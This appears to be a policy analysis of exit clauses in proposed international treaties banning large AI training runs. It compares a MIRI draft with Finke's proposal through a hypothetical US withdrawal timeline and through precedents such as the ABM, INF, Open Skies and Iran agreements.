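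Making a treaty hard to leave can also lead governments to break it. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and so to want a plausible way out. A government without one is more likely to break the agreement openly, especially if the other members cannot switch off its chips. It may also cheat in secret instead of announcing its departure, which would be worse for everyone else.

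An exit clause meant as insurance can also be used by later leaders who never wanted the agreement. Before the European Union's 2004 enlargement, the countries about to join campaigned for an exit clause, with support from Britain and Denmark, as a safeguard against future policies they might dislike. Britain used the clause in 2017 under a prime minister who had taken office the year before. A president who signs an AI ban might need an exit clause to win over doubtful senators, but a successor who shared their doubts could then use it to withdraw.

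### A president who promised to leave

Suppose an AI agreement takes effect in July 2027, and in November 2028 Americans elect a president who campaigned on leaving it. The new president starts the withdrawal on the first day in office.

| Date | MIRI draft | Finke, with an exit clause | Finke, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2029 | The president gives notice; the ban still applies | The president gives notice; the ban still applies | No right to give notice |
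| February to April 2029 | The United States should start removing or disabling its chips | Companies prepare, but cannot train above the cap | The ban applies |
| May 20, 2029 | Surrender should be under way | The exit takes effect and the chips stay | The ban applies |
| January 20, 2030 | The exit takes effect; no large clusters should remain | Eight months of unrestricted training have passed | The ban applies |
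| July 2032 | The agreement continues for any remaining members | The first term ends for any remaining members | The agreement ends unless the members agree to continue |

Under the MIRI draft, a withdrawal notice would change little in the first weeks. Training runs above 10²² operations would still need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. By spring the chips should be leaving, and inspectors would know where to find them because members have to keep large clusters in declared facilities. But the president has promised voters advanced AI and cannot deliver it without chips. At the draft's prices, 100,000 top-end chips in a data centre are worth about $3 billion, and this president seems very unlikely to order companies to wreck them.

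More likely, a president would give notice and keep the chips. Article XV does not make withdrawal conditional on surrendering them, so the United States would be out in January 2030, though still responsible for having broken the agreement. Drafters could delay withdrawal until inspectors had certified the surrender, but a president who ignored the surrender requirement would probably ignore the delay too.

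Under Finke's exit clause, the president would not have to surrender anything. Companies could spend the four months hiring, collecting data and testing their methods on small runs, then start large runs on May 20. If China gave notice in the same week as the United States, it would be out of the treaty within days of the American exit.

If the agreement had no exit clause, the president could ask every other member to consent to withdrawal, or claim a fundamental change of circumstances. That claim would be weak because the change has to be unforeseen. Negotiators who left out the clause because they thought no outsider could catch up had evidently considered whether one might. Waiting would be easier, since the agreement would expire about six months before the president's term ended.

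Congress might still slow the president down under any of these drafts. The MIRI draft obliges members to write penalties into their own law, and any other ban on private companies would also need domestic rules. An American statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, so a president without a majority in Congress could leave the agreement while companies were still barred from training large models. The Justice Department could decline to prosecute them, but companies might hesitate to invest billions on the expectation that it would.

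### Who would take away the chips?

During the notice year, the United States would still sit on the MIRI draft's two-member council. The council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection, find a violation or call for sanctions, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to abstain. The United States could therefore block any of these, and it would help decide who received its chips. If China gave notice too, both members responsible for approving the recipients would be leaving the treaty.

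The other members of the website's 15-member council could outvote the United States, but somebody would still have to act on the vote. The Senate would also be less likely to accept such a council.

Article XII also lets any member take protective action by itself on credible evidence, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. China would probably be the only member able to take such action against the United States. Scher and colleagues cite as examples the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 2025 strikes on Iran, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

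Members also promise not to retaliate against justified protective actions, but that promise would no longer bind the United States once it left. If Chinese leaders were considering a strike on American data centres, they would therefore have a reason to strike before the notice period ended. More probably they would decide that an attack was not worth the risk of nuclear war and start training large models themselves.

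Suppliers might have more influence. Under the MIRI draft, only members may own large numbers of AI chips, and Taiwan, which makes most of them, could apply the rules without formally joining. If Taiwan stopped deliveries, American companies would have to rely on domestic factories and the chips they already had. But their existing chips would keep working for years, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

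Scher and colleagues mention two stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips ran only with continuing approval from several governments, which could then shut down a departing member's chips. Or members could place important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them. Neither safeguard would depend on the departing president's cooperation, but both would require an American president to let foreign governments, probably including China's, decide whether American companies could keep using their chips. A country with the locked chips on its soil could also spend the notice period trying to defeat the locks.

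### What a fixed end date does

Finke's end date makes the surrender problem less pressing, but it leaves the decision to whoever governs after five years. In the example, that is the president who ran against the agreement. This president could let it lapse by refusing to agree on what comes next, without giving notice, stating reasons or breaking any rule. If the members were China and the NATO countries, as Finke assumes, more than 30 governments would have the same power. Finke suggests that a smaller group could decide instead, but that group would surely include the United States.

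Finke acknowledges other drawbacks. Companies that expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing larger training runs, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby. A five-year agreement would also span at least one American presidential election, and two if it began less than a year before one.

The argument for an end date is that governments unsure how dangerous advanced AI is might accept a five-year treaty but not a permanent one. The NPT's members extended its 25-year term indefinitely, and coffee producers kept cooperating through a series of short agreements. New START is a mixed precedent, since one US president extended it and the next let it expire.

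### The drafts' terms and the five exits

The table applies the stricter terms to the five exits, assuming that everything else stayed the same.

| Exit | Twelve months' notice | Surrender before leaving | No exit clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Delayed to December 2002 | Probably an open breach instead | Blocked in law |
| INF Treaty | Delayed to February 2020 | Untouched, since the United States had no banned missiles | Untouched, since Russia's breach was a separate legal ground |
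| Open Skies Treaty | Probably blocked | Untouched | Probably blocked in law |
| Iran nuclear deal | Delayed to May 2019 | Untouched | Untouched, since the deal had no exit clause |
| NPT (North Korea) | Delayed on paper | Refused | Blocked in law, with little practical effect |

A longer notice period would probably have saved only American membership of Open Skies. The exit would not have taken effect until May 2021, so Joe Biden could have cancelled it. The notices for the ABM and INF treaties and the announcement on Iran all came with more than a year left in the president's term. Finke's four-month notice period would have let the United States leave the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties two months sooner than it did.

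The surrender rule would have affected the ABM Treaty more than any other American case. A comparable clause would have made George W. Bush certify that the United States could not build a nationwide missile defence after leaving, when building one was his reason to leave. He might have stayed, but the law calling for deployment would have pushed him towards openly breaching the treaty. With no exit clause he would have been in much the same position, except that he could have argued, as some Republicans already did, that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved.

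The rule fits North Korea best, since it would have required the country to give up its reactor, plutonium plant and used fuel. But North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and nobody was prepared to take the material by force.

A five-year term might have ended the ABM Treaty long before 2001. Renewals would have come due in 1977, 1982 and 1987, the last two under Ronald Reagan, who disliked the treaty's limits but never had to decide whether to renew it. The 1987 renewal would have come during the disputes over testing and the Krasnoyarsk radar, and it is doubtful that he would have signed it.
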